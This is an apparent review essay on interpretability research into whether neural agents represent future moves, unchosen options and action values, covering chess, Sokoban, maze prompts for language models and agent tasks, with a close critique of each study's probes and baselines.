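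Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network works out future moves without tree search. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. From the activations for a puzzle's starting position, a simple probe predicted the best third move (Leela's move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy.

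They also used activation patching, which tests whether the network's output depends on particular activations. They changed each board slightly so that the original best first move was no longer best, and ran the network on both boards. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. At layer 10 of 15, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the first move's square also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, copying the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

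Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended both methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy generally fell with distance, though the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than Leela's own fifth. For the seventh move, accuracy was only slightly higher than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had an effect in most types of puzzle, and patching the seventh's had a small effect.

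Probing and patching give different results for the opponent's moves. In puzzles where the first five moves all land on different squares, probes found the opponent's squares with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Cruz suggests that the network uses the opponent's moves less directly. Jenner and colleagues offer two other explanations for the second move, which is the opponent's first reply. The reply may be too obvious to need much processing, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. Patching also detects only information that differs between the two boards, so if the opponent's reply is the same on both, there may be nothing different to copy from its square.

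The first move could also explain the disagreement. If a probe infers the reply from Leela's first move and the board, it can succeed even if the network doesn't store the reply on the square where the reply lands, and patching that square would then have no effect. The puzzles make this inference easy. The main dataset includes only puzzles in which even the weaker network gives the opponent's best reply a probability above 70% once the first move is on the board. In 83% of these puzzles, the reply also lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, so a predictor given only Leela's first move would find the reply's square that often.

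The first move could predict the third quite well, because a sacrifice next to the king usually prepares a particular follow-up, but the strength of this relationship is unknown. If the third move is legal from the start, Leela's policy may also already give it some probability as a first move. Cruz's random network can't control for either effect, because it has no skilled policy. A better baseline would use the board and Leela's probabilities for all first moves.

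One of Cruz's experiments comes closer to separating the later move from the first. It uses 609 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each leads to a different third move. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. General damage to the network would be unlikely to favour the rival line so consistently, so the information on that square seems to support one first move in particular. The plotted groups are small, at 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effect varies among them. Patching also can't show whether the square holds a future move or a feature of the current board that makes the first move attractive. Cruz acknowledges that the results don't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

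### A map of future pushes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned its policy and value from reward alone, without an explicit model of the game. The agent solves 97.3% of new levels, each with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 memory activations for every square, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

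The researchers gave every square two labels, which they read off from what the agent went on to do:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction in which the agent next enters the square, or "never" if it doesn't enter it again.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off the square, or "never".

They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. One probe saw only the activations for the square in question, and another saw the 3×3 patch around it. The baselines were linear probes on the raw observation of the same squares. Averaging the published F1 scores for the five labels gives these results for the last layer:

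| Target | Squares the probe sees | F1 from activations | F1 from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The baselines are weak because the observation of a single square gives only its contents, such as a wall, a box or a target. That is hardly enough to predict which way the agent will cross the square. The activations for that square, however, already contain information from the whole board. A fairer input baseline would give a nonlinear predictor the whole board.

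The baselines also omit the agent's next move, but a rough calculation shows that this move could explain little of the probe's score. If the four directions are equally common, the published precision and recall imply that about 80% of squares have the approach label "never". About 13 squares are then labeled with a direction, and the next move determines the label of one of them. A predictor that was given the next move and answered "never" for every other square would reach an F1 of about 0.29, compared with the probe's 0.85.

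A better predictor could extrapolate from the next move, since an agent that enters a corridor usually continues along it. It could also use the value, which reflects how much of the level remains. But one move and one number can't easily specify a dozen directions across the board, so the residual gain is probably large, though still worth measuring.

Two further results make the next move an even less likely explanation. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps before it could act. The probes' F1 rose over the 15 extra rounds of computation even though the board, and so the agent's observation, didn't change. The agent's preferred first move may have improved during the pause too. The researchers also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, and these beat the observation baseline only slightly. The agent therefore doesn't seem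 to hold a list of actions from which a probe could decode the directions.

Later work on a similar network supports this view. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a Sokoban agent and found that particular channels of its recurrent state encode future moves. High activation at a location means that if a box is there, the agent will push it in the channel's direction. The agent's next move alone would not be enough to produce such a map.

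### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these directions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction to those for the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

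| Layer | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions of similar size often worked too, and their success varied widely between random probes, so almost any disturbance can sometimes turn the agent away from the short route. The 200 levels of each type are also rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The difference is still large, particularly for the agent's own route.

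These edits could still work by changing one action at a time. The "never" edit was repeated at every step, so it might just have stopped the agent from entering the next square on the short route. A better test uses levels where one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent normally pushes the first box onto the nearby target, which blocks the corridor, and it solved none of the 200 levels without extra time to compute.

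The researchers edited the agent's representation to mark the entrance as a square it would later step onto. At the second layer, this edit alone was highly successful at getting the agent to move the box aside and solve the level. In the example they show, the edit marks a later step upwards, but the agent first has to push the box to the right. A direction that encoded only "go up now" would be unlikely to produce that push, so this is good evidence that a representation of a later move can change the present one.

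### A probe for the path not taken

An agent eventually carries out its later moves, so its behaviour supplies the labels for them, but an option it rejects never appears in that behaviour. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for representations of rejected options in the language model Gemma-4-31B-it. Each prompt described a small maze as a list of rules linking states with arbitrary names. The model had to choose between actions A and B, which led along separate branches to different rewards. A separate program supplied the correct answers by tracing every path.

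The first plan was to probe for the final state of the unchosen branch. In all 300 pilot mazes, however, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a predictor could find it by reading a number. Sion chose the state two steps along the unchosen branch instead, in mazes four steps deep. The probe had to pick it from six names, using the activations just before the model's answer. It scored each name c by

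score(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

where z is the list of activations, U and V are learned matrices, and e(c) is the model's input code for the name, taken out of context.

The test used pairs of mazes that differed in the unchosen branch but had the same best action. It included only pairs in which the model chose correctly in both mazes, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right in both. Sion preregistered the test, fixing the probe and the decision rule before opening the test data. The probe had to beat four baselines, with the 95% confidence interval for each difference entirely above zero.

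On 293 pairs from 200 families of related mazes, the probe's paired accuracy was 0.020 (interval 0.007 to 0.038). Two independent guesses among six names would both be right in 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028. The strongest baseline scored 0.195 using seven simple features of the prompt's text and the model's choice of A or B, without tracing any paths. The probe scored 0.174 lower than this baseline (interval 0.129 to 0.220), so it failed the preregistered test.

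Subtracting separate scores can hide a gain, but that is unlikely to have changed the conclusion here, since the probe scored no better than guessing. However, further diagnostics on the development data showed that the probe was a poor measuring tool. It couldn't reliably identify even the first state on the chosen branch, although that state appears in the prompt. Other linear probes decoded the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the activations contained information about the choice, but this probe couldn't connect them to arbitrary names.

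### Reconstruction by elimination

Sion then replaced the out-of-context codes with "keys", the model's activations at each name in the prompt. These can contain information about the name's place in the maze. In the best configuration, paired accuracy rose to about 0.69, which looks like strong evidence that the model represents the path it didn't take.

A small example shows why it isn't. Suppose the model chooses A under these rules:

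- A leads to *kel*, and *kel* leads to *mun*.
- B leads to *dor*, and *dor* leads to *sev*.

Only *mun* and *sev* are two steps from the start. A decoder that identifies *mun* as the state on the chosen path can therefore output *sev* by elimination, without any separate information about the unchosen path. If it identifies the chosen state 90% of the time, it will also identify the unchosen one 90% of the time.

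Sion tested this strategy with a control that predicted the chosen path's state and then picked the other name. The control reached a paired accuracy of 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe for the unchosen state. More test data wouldn't have helped, because the chosen state and the list of names always determine the target. Sion therefore abandoned a planned confirmatory test and redesigned the mazes.

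### Matched worlds and the 50% limit

In the new mazes, *dor* would lead to both *sev* and a third state, *tam*. One of them continues towards a reward, while the other starts an equally long chain that ends without one. The probe has to find the state that leads to the reward. Each maze has a matched partner in which *sev* and *tam* swap roles:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | A | A |
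| Chosen path | Through *kel* and *mun* | Through *kel* and *mun* |
| Candidates on the unchosen branch | *sev* and *tam* | *sev* and *tam* |
| Correct answer | *sev* | *tam* |

Knowing the chosen path no longer helps, because both candidates are on the other branch. Sion also lengthened the dead-end chains so that how often a name appeared in the prompt couldn't reveal the answer.

Sion put the rules that change after the candidates' names so that the keys would be the same in both worlds. Gemma's activations for a word depend only on that word and the text before it, so the changed rules can't affect the keys. Sion checked 1,000 pairs and found the keys identical bit for bit.

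A decoder limited to this fixed information can't exceed 50% accuracy. Its inputs are the choice a, the two candidates and their keys k(*sev*) and k(*tam*). These are the same in both worlds of a pair, so a deterministic decoder must give the same answer in both. The correct answer is *sev* in the first world and *tam* in the second, so the decoder is right in at most one world of each pair.

Random guessing doesn't help either. Suppose the decoder answers *sev* with probability p and *tam* with probability q. These probabilities are also the same in both worlds, so its expected accuracy is

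(p + q) / 2 ≤ 1/2

because p + q can't exceed 1. The proof requires only that the decoder's randomness is unrelated to which world it is in.

The design also controls for the exact value. The swap changes which state leads to the reward but not the reward or its distance, so both actions have the same true value in each world. Because the prompts differ, the model's own value estimate and its exact probability for A could still differ slightly. The proof doesn't cover a decoder that receives either of them.

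The same design could settle the question about Leela's third move. It would need pairs of positions in which Leela's first move and the opponent's reply are the same, but a small change elsewhere on the board switches the third move between two squares. A predictor limited to the first two moves couldn't exceed 50% accuracy on those pairs. Leela's other move probabilities might differ between the positions, so the baseline would still need to include them.

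### Why 25% was the wrong null

Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds and compare their share with 25%, the chance level if the two answers were independent (0.5 × 0.5). But the worlds in a pair are almost identical, so a probe's answers may be strongly correlated even when it has no information about the target.

Suppose a probe gives different answers to the two worlds in a share f of pairs. When its answers are the same, it can't be right in both. When they differ and it is guessing, it has both right half of the time and both wrong the other half. The chance of paired success is therefore f/2:

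| Probe with no information about the target | Right in both worlds | Right per world |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer to both | 0% | 50% |
| Answers independently | 25% | 50% |
| Always gives different answers | 50% | 50% |

The last case is plausible because a probe might detect the change in the rules without having learned which version goes with which state. In a simulation of such a probe, comparing paired success with 25% produced a false finding every time.

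Sion changed the analysis before collecting activations for the new mazes. The new test uses accuracy per world, which is 50% by chance in all three cases, and treats each family of mazes as one unit. It subtracts 50% from each family's average accuracy, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times to see how often their overall average is at least as high as the real one. If the probe is guessing, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one of the same size. Sion simulated 5,000 datasets with independent answers and 5,000 with opposite answers. The test gave false positives in 2.5% of the first group and 2.2% of the second. The intended rate was 2.5%.

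### What the result of 0.521 means

The first run on the new mazes was inconclusive. The probe scored 0.479 on the unchosen path, but it also failed a positive control, a task that a working probe should be able to do. It identified the first state on the chosen path from twelve names 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion required.

Sion added more mazes, used the positive control to choose a new layer, and tested the probe on families that had played no part in training or layer selection. This time the probe passed:

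| What the probe had to find | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen path | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
| Continuation of the chosen path | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Continuation of the unchosen path, identical keys | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |
| Continuation of the unchosen path, keys free to differ | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 |

With identical keys, the probe found no clear sign of the unchosen continuation (141 families, p = 0.18). This failure is more informative than the preregistered probe's because the same probe could read the chosen path. It counts against the idea that, just before it answers, the model keeps the unchosen continuation in a form as readable as the chosen one.

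The interval reaches 0.557, so a small advantage remains possible and the result doesn't show that the information is absent. Sion set no minimum margin for this comparison. With a margin of 5 points above chance, the verdict would be undecided, and with a margin of 10 points it would be negative. The result is also exploratory. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of the observed size, and decided not to run it.

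The probe also read activations at only one point in the prompt, immediately before the answer. Gemma might represent the unchosen continuation earlier, at the rules that changed, just as the text-planning models represented the contents of distant containers where the prompt stated them. Or Gemma may answer without using the continuation, because the rewards of the two branches are enough to choose between A and B. The analysis excludes the mazes where the model chose incorrectly, about 27% of the total.

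When the changed rules came before the candidates' names, accuracy rose to 0.703. The keys could then contain the answer, so the 50% limit didn't apply. But a decoder given only the keys scored 0.445, and the probe beat the strongest of three controls by 18.6 points, so the activations before the answer seem to contribute information when combined with the keys. Sion ran this comparison after seeing the results. It also trained the controls on a mixture of maze types, which may have weakened them.

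Even a clear success with identical keys wouldn't have shown that the model simulates the rejected path step by step. The model could work backwards from the reward, or encode the changed rules in some other way that a probe can read.

The result is more positive for the chosen path. In 26 families, the keys also stayed identical when the two possible continuations of the chosen path swapped roles, and the probe scored 0.712 (0.596 to 0.827). Controls that used only the choice and the keys scored exactly 0.50, so the activations seem to contain information about the path ahead beyond the letter A or B. But Sion selected this small group afterwards, and only the mazes for the unchosen path had been designed to keep the keys identical. A fair comparison would need new mazes that keep them identical for both paths.

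## Language-model agents: separating a represented value or outcome from the chosen action

In most of the cases so far, a probe for a fact about the game might have picked up the agent's value. A probe meant to find the value can also pick up a fact about the game. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues found this problem in agents that play Pong, a game in which two players each move a paddle and try to hit a ball past the other. The agent they studied most had one network for choosing actions and another for estimating the value.

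### A value probe that found the ball

The probe was trained to find the value without labels. Each moment of a game was recorded twice, once from each player's point of view. One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. Training therefore pushed the probe's two outputs to add up to zero. A second term in the training loss discouraged the trivial solution of outputting 0 for both players.

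The unsupervised probe found the value in the last layer of the value network. In the action network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching, which the researchers recognised from visualisations of the probe's output during play. Only a supervised probe, trained on the value network's outputs, could find the value in the action network.

The ball's side meets the training conditions at least as well as the value does. If a probe outputs +1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side, the two players' outputs always add up to zero. The agent's value estimate stayed roughly even until the ball had passed a paddle, so for most of a rally it was close to the answer that the second term discouraged. The probe's outputs for the ball's side were never close to that answer.

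Dumas and colleagues didn't measure how closely their probes matched the value or thoroughly test a normalisation meant to remove the two ball features. The evidence is informal, but labels alone wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the ball's position also helps predict the value. A commenter on their post suggested a better test, moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by an increasing amount. If the ball's position and direction stay the same, only a probe that detects the value should respond.

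### Where the action and the value disagree

*Represented but Not Used* estimates the value of each action for three language models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and gpt-oss-20b. One of its tasks is WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent reads a shopping instruction, searches, clicks and buys. The reward runs from 0 to 1, depending on how well the purchase matches the instruction. The researchers estimate the values like this:

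1. Follow the model's own play to a page where it would click on a product and at least one other product is available.
2. Sample 48 actions from the model. Keep its preferred product and up to two others that it samples most often.
3. For each of these products, click on it and let the model finish the task 40 times.
4. Average the 40 final rewards.

A linear probe then predicts which of two products has the higher average reward. Its input is the difference between the model's activations at the two product identifiers in the prompt, taken before the model chooses.

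The other task, Grid, is a 5×5 map with hidden obstacles. The agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell it has already discovered. The value of a move is minus the number of steps that would remain to the goal after it, assuming undiscovered cells have no obstacles. A linear probe predicts the values of all four moves at once.

The paper compares the model's choice with the action that the probe ranks higher. "Right" means that the action has the higher estimated value:

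| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

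In WebShop, the probe and the model disagree on about half of the comparisons. These disagreements make it possible to tell value from action. A probe that detects only the model's choice would be right exactly when the model picks the better product.

For Qwen2.5 7B in WebShop, the probe is right in 83% of the cases where the model chooses well and 86% of those where it chooses badly. Overall, the probe is right 84% of the time, while copying the model's choice would be right only 49% of the time, so the choice can't explain the probe's score.

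The paper puts more weight on the asymmetry between the two kinds of disagreement, but this is weaker evidence. Any predictor much more accurate than the agent will be right in many cases where the agent is wrong. A route-planning program that read the map in the Grid prompt would show the same asymmetry, but its results would not be evidence about the model's activations.

The input baselines therefore matter. In Grid, the baseline ranks moves by their distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. The probes did much better than this baseline when a known obstacle forced a detour. But other linear probes recovered the discovered map from the activations, with 96% to 98% of cells correct for the two models whose scores are clear. A fairer baseline would be a nonlinear predictor that also has the map. In WebShop, the baseline ranks products by how well their words match the instruction, which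 the paper describes as a particularly strong reference for shopping.

Neither baseline includes the model's probability for each action, which also reflects how close the model came to picking the other product. Conditional probing could show whether adding the activations improves a predictor that already has both the probabilities and the word matches.

The estimated values are also noisy. If rewards for one product have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 rewards each has a standard error of about 0.09. The study keeps every pair whose averages differ, so in some pairs the "better" product has the higher average only by chance. The model's choice will look wrong in half of those pairs, but they lower the probe's score too, so they can't explain why the probe does better than the model. The pairs also come from pages where the model's samples included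 different products. The model may have been unusually undecided on those pages, so its error rate there may not be typical of its shopping.

### The same words with different outcomes

*EVOKE* probes for an action's outcome instead of its value. Its main games come from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. The model reads the goal, the history and a candidate action. Before the game carries out the action, five linear probes use the model's activations at the action's last word to predict whether the target object will then be held, hot, clean, cool, or in the container that the action names.

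The researchers supply the candidate actions, including some that fail, so the probe can't succeed just by finding out what the agent chose. The words of the action may still give the outcome away, so the most useful test is again the subset in which the same words led to different outcomes within one game. These are the balanced accuracies on that subset for two of the outcomes:

| Predictor | Object held | Object in the named container |
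|---|---|---|
| Words of the action | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| Assumption that nothing changes | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Words of the goal, history and action | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Activations of a network with random weights | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Activations of Qwen2.5 3B | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Same activations, control task | 56.9% | 60.2% |

The Qwen2.5 model was not trained on these games. In the control task, each action type has a fixed random label, so the low score suggests that the probe doesn't succeed by memorising action types. The history baseline only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can't track where objects are. A program that did track them might match the model. The result shows that the model combines the action with its situation, and that a linear probe can read the outcome.

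The action's value could still contribute to the probe's accuracy. "Take mug 1 from shelf 2" works only if the mug is there, and an action that fails rarely has any value. If the model assigns low probability to impossible actions, a probe could also use that probability to predict the outcome. The baseline should therefore include the model's probability for the candidate action and an estimate of the action's value.

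*EVOKE* could also support a stricter test. It has 812 pairs of goals that share the same state, history and available actions but call for different actions. Changing the goal changes an action's value but not its effects. If a probe's prediction for the same action changed with the goal, the probe would probably be detecting the value.

After training on demonstrations, the model chose correctly under both goals in 19.5% of these pairs. This rose to 46.8% after further training to rank the same actions under different goals. Yet on the same-words subset, the outcome probes scored at least 97.9% on both versions. A model can therefore choose badly even when outcomes can be decoded from it. Part of the improvement may come from the model understanding the goals better rather than using the outcomes more.

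### Elapsed time as a stand-in for value

Time can also be confounded with value. If an agent usually wins, its value tends to rise as a game goes on, so a probe could score well by detecting the move number. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in robot policies trained to imitate actions. The probe's target was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left in successful attempts, and 0 throughout failed ones. At step 60, for example, the target is about 0.83 for an attempt that succeeds about 20 steps later and about 0.41 for one that succeeds about 90 steps later.

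The main probe picked the moment with the higher target in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs whose targets differed by at least 0.2. Both moments in each pair came from the same task and time step, so neither the task nor the elapsed time can explain this score. The label-shuffling control adds little, because randomly swapping the correct answer within each pair gives about 50% for any probe.

The matching doesn't control for the robot's action or show that the information comes from learning to act. On new tasks, probes reached an R² of 0.55 on the robot policy Pi0.5 and 0.51 on each of two general image encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't choose actions. Much of the signal may come from how the scene looks when an attempt is going well.

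### Measuring the gap between belief and action

A value or belief that is separate from the action may still not influence it. The poker-playing language models, for example, often acted poorly on beliefs that a probe could decode. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tries to measure this mismatch. Its agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid. The prompt shows the whole grid, and the model reasons in text before each move. The data cover 200 games and 3,194 decisions.

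Probes estimate the agent's belief, a probability for every combination of position, key and door. The values come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent prefers from what it does. The researchers fit a value function g, a linear function of each state's average activations, so that the agent's moves become as likely as possible under

P(a given s) = exp(g(s after a)) / Σ exp(g(s after a′))

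where the sum covers all four moves a′. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best move under its estimated belief:

gap = max E[g(s after a′)] − E[g(s after a)]

The maximum is over the four moves, and E averages over the belief. In the paper's worked example, the agent moved right, which had an expected value of 2.47. Moving up had an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48.

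The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The state was harder to decode after reasoning. On new states, decoding accuracy fell from 34.8% to 13.1% for the exact position and from 100% to 89.5% for whether the agent had the key. The paper concludes that the model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs without its beliefs becoming more precise.

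That conclusion depends heavily on the estimated values, which come from the agent's own moves and so aren't an independent measure of what it should prefer. The researchers also fitted separate value functions before and after reasoning. The first predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves on new states, and the second predicted 45.2%. The gap could have fallen partly because the second function fits better or because its values are on a different scale.

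The position score after reasoning also needs an action baseline. With four moves, a predictor given only the chosen move can output at most four different positions. If all 39 open cells were equally common, its accuracy could reach 4/39, or 10.3%, which isn't far below the 13.1% measured after reasoning. Agents visit some cells more often than others, so the real limit could be higher. The 34.8% measured before reasoning is much harder to explain by the chosen move alone.

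The model's answers to direct questions give simpler evidence of a mismatch. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, but the correctness of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. However, the researchers asked these questions in separate runs, so the answers may contain information that the model didn't use when it moved.

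### When editing a representation doesn't change the action

The same study tested what can change the model's move, focusing on the activations at up to 12 of the last tokens (words or word fragments) of the reasoning. A nonlinear probe on these activations predicted how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

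| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add a sentence claiming that the model's second choice is correct | The model switches to it in 62.5% to 100% of cases, less often when it is more confident |
| Replace the reasoning with part of the reasoning from another decision | The other decision's move gets a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, the original move 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Add a direction associated with a target move to the activations | The model picks the target move in 3.6% of cases |
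| Add a random direction of the same size | The model picks the target move in 3.6% of cases |
| Replace a small part of the activations with those from another decision | The model never picks the other decision's move |
| Replace all the activations at those tokens | The model picks the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer tested |

The text clearly influences the model's move, while targeted edits to the activations did no better than random ones. The model may still use its representation of the grid to choose a move, because none of these edits targeted the agent's position, the key or the door. The probe measured how decisive the model was, rather than which move it favored or where it represented the agent.

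The edits also left most of the reasoning in place. They covered 12 tokens, less than 1% of a typical trace (the median length was 1,480 tokens), and the model could still attend to earlier text that supported its original move. Later layers can also undo an edit, as sometimes happened in Othello-GPT. The researchers had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method would have detected an effect. They therefore limit their conclusion to the layers, directions and edits they tried.

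*Represented but Not Used* found a similar failure with its value probes. Editing the activations just enough to change the decoded value had little effect on the model's preferences. This can happen even if the model uses the value. Suppose a layer has two activations:

x₁ = v + c

x₂ = c / 10

Here v is the value of an action, c is an irrelevant preference, and the model chooses by x₁ alone. A probe can recover the value exactly as x₁ − 10x₂. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 1/101 to x₁ and subtracts 10/101 from x₂. This edit hardly changes the model's choice because x₁ rises by only about 0.01, whereas a real increase of 1 in v would raise x₁ by 1. The model does use the value, although c sometimes leads it to the wrong action, but editing along the probe's direction is a poor way to change the model's choice.

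The paper's alternative, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activations change when the values do. In Grid, the researchers compare prompts that differ only in whether one cell is free or blocked. They fit a matrix B that predicts the change in activations, Δh, from the change in decoded values, Δv:

minimise Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

The second term penalises large entries in B. In the example above, if changes in c are unrelated to changes in v, this method finds that the value moves x₁ but not x₂. In the experiments, its edits influenced the models' preferences more consistently than edits along the probe's direction, especially in later layers.

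The researchers then used the value probe to pick a better action and these edits to push the model towards it. Qwen2.5 7B's success rate on 100 Grid maps rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5 32B's average WebShop reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. For gpt-oss-20b, success in Grid rose only from 58% to 64%, which could be chance, but the edits changed 16.9% of its decisions. Activation edits can therefore change this model's moves in a similar task, so the edits in the belief-action study more likely failed because of the particular edits used than because the model is hard to steer in general.

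The success of these edits doesn't prove that they change the value. Blocking a cell often changes the model's preferred move as well as the values of the moves, so the learned edit may contain the new move itself. The researchers acknowledge that the change in the prompt may affect more than the value. A stricter test would derive the edit only from pairs in which blocking a cell changes the values but not the model's action probabilities. If that edit still changed the model's choice in new positions where the values favor a different move, a stored action would be a much less likely explanation.
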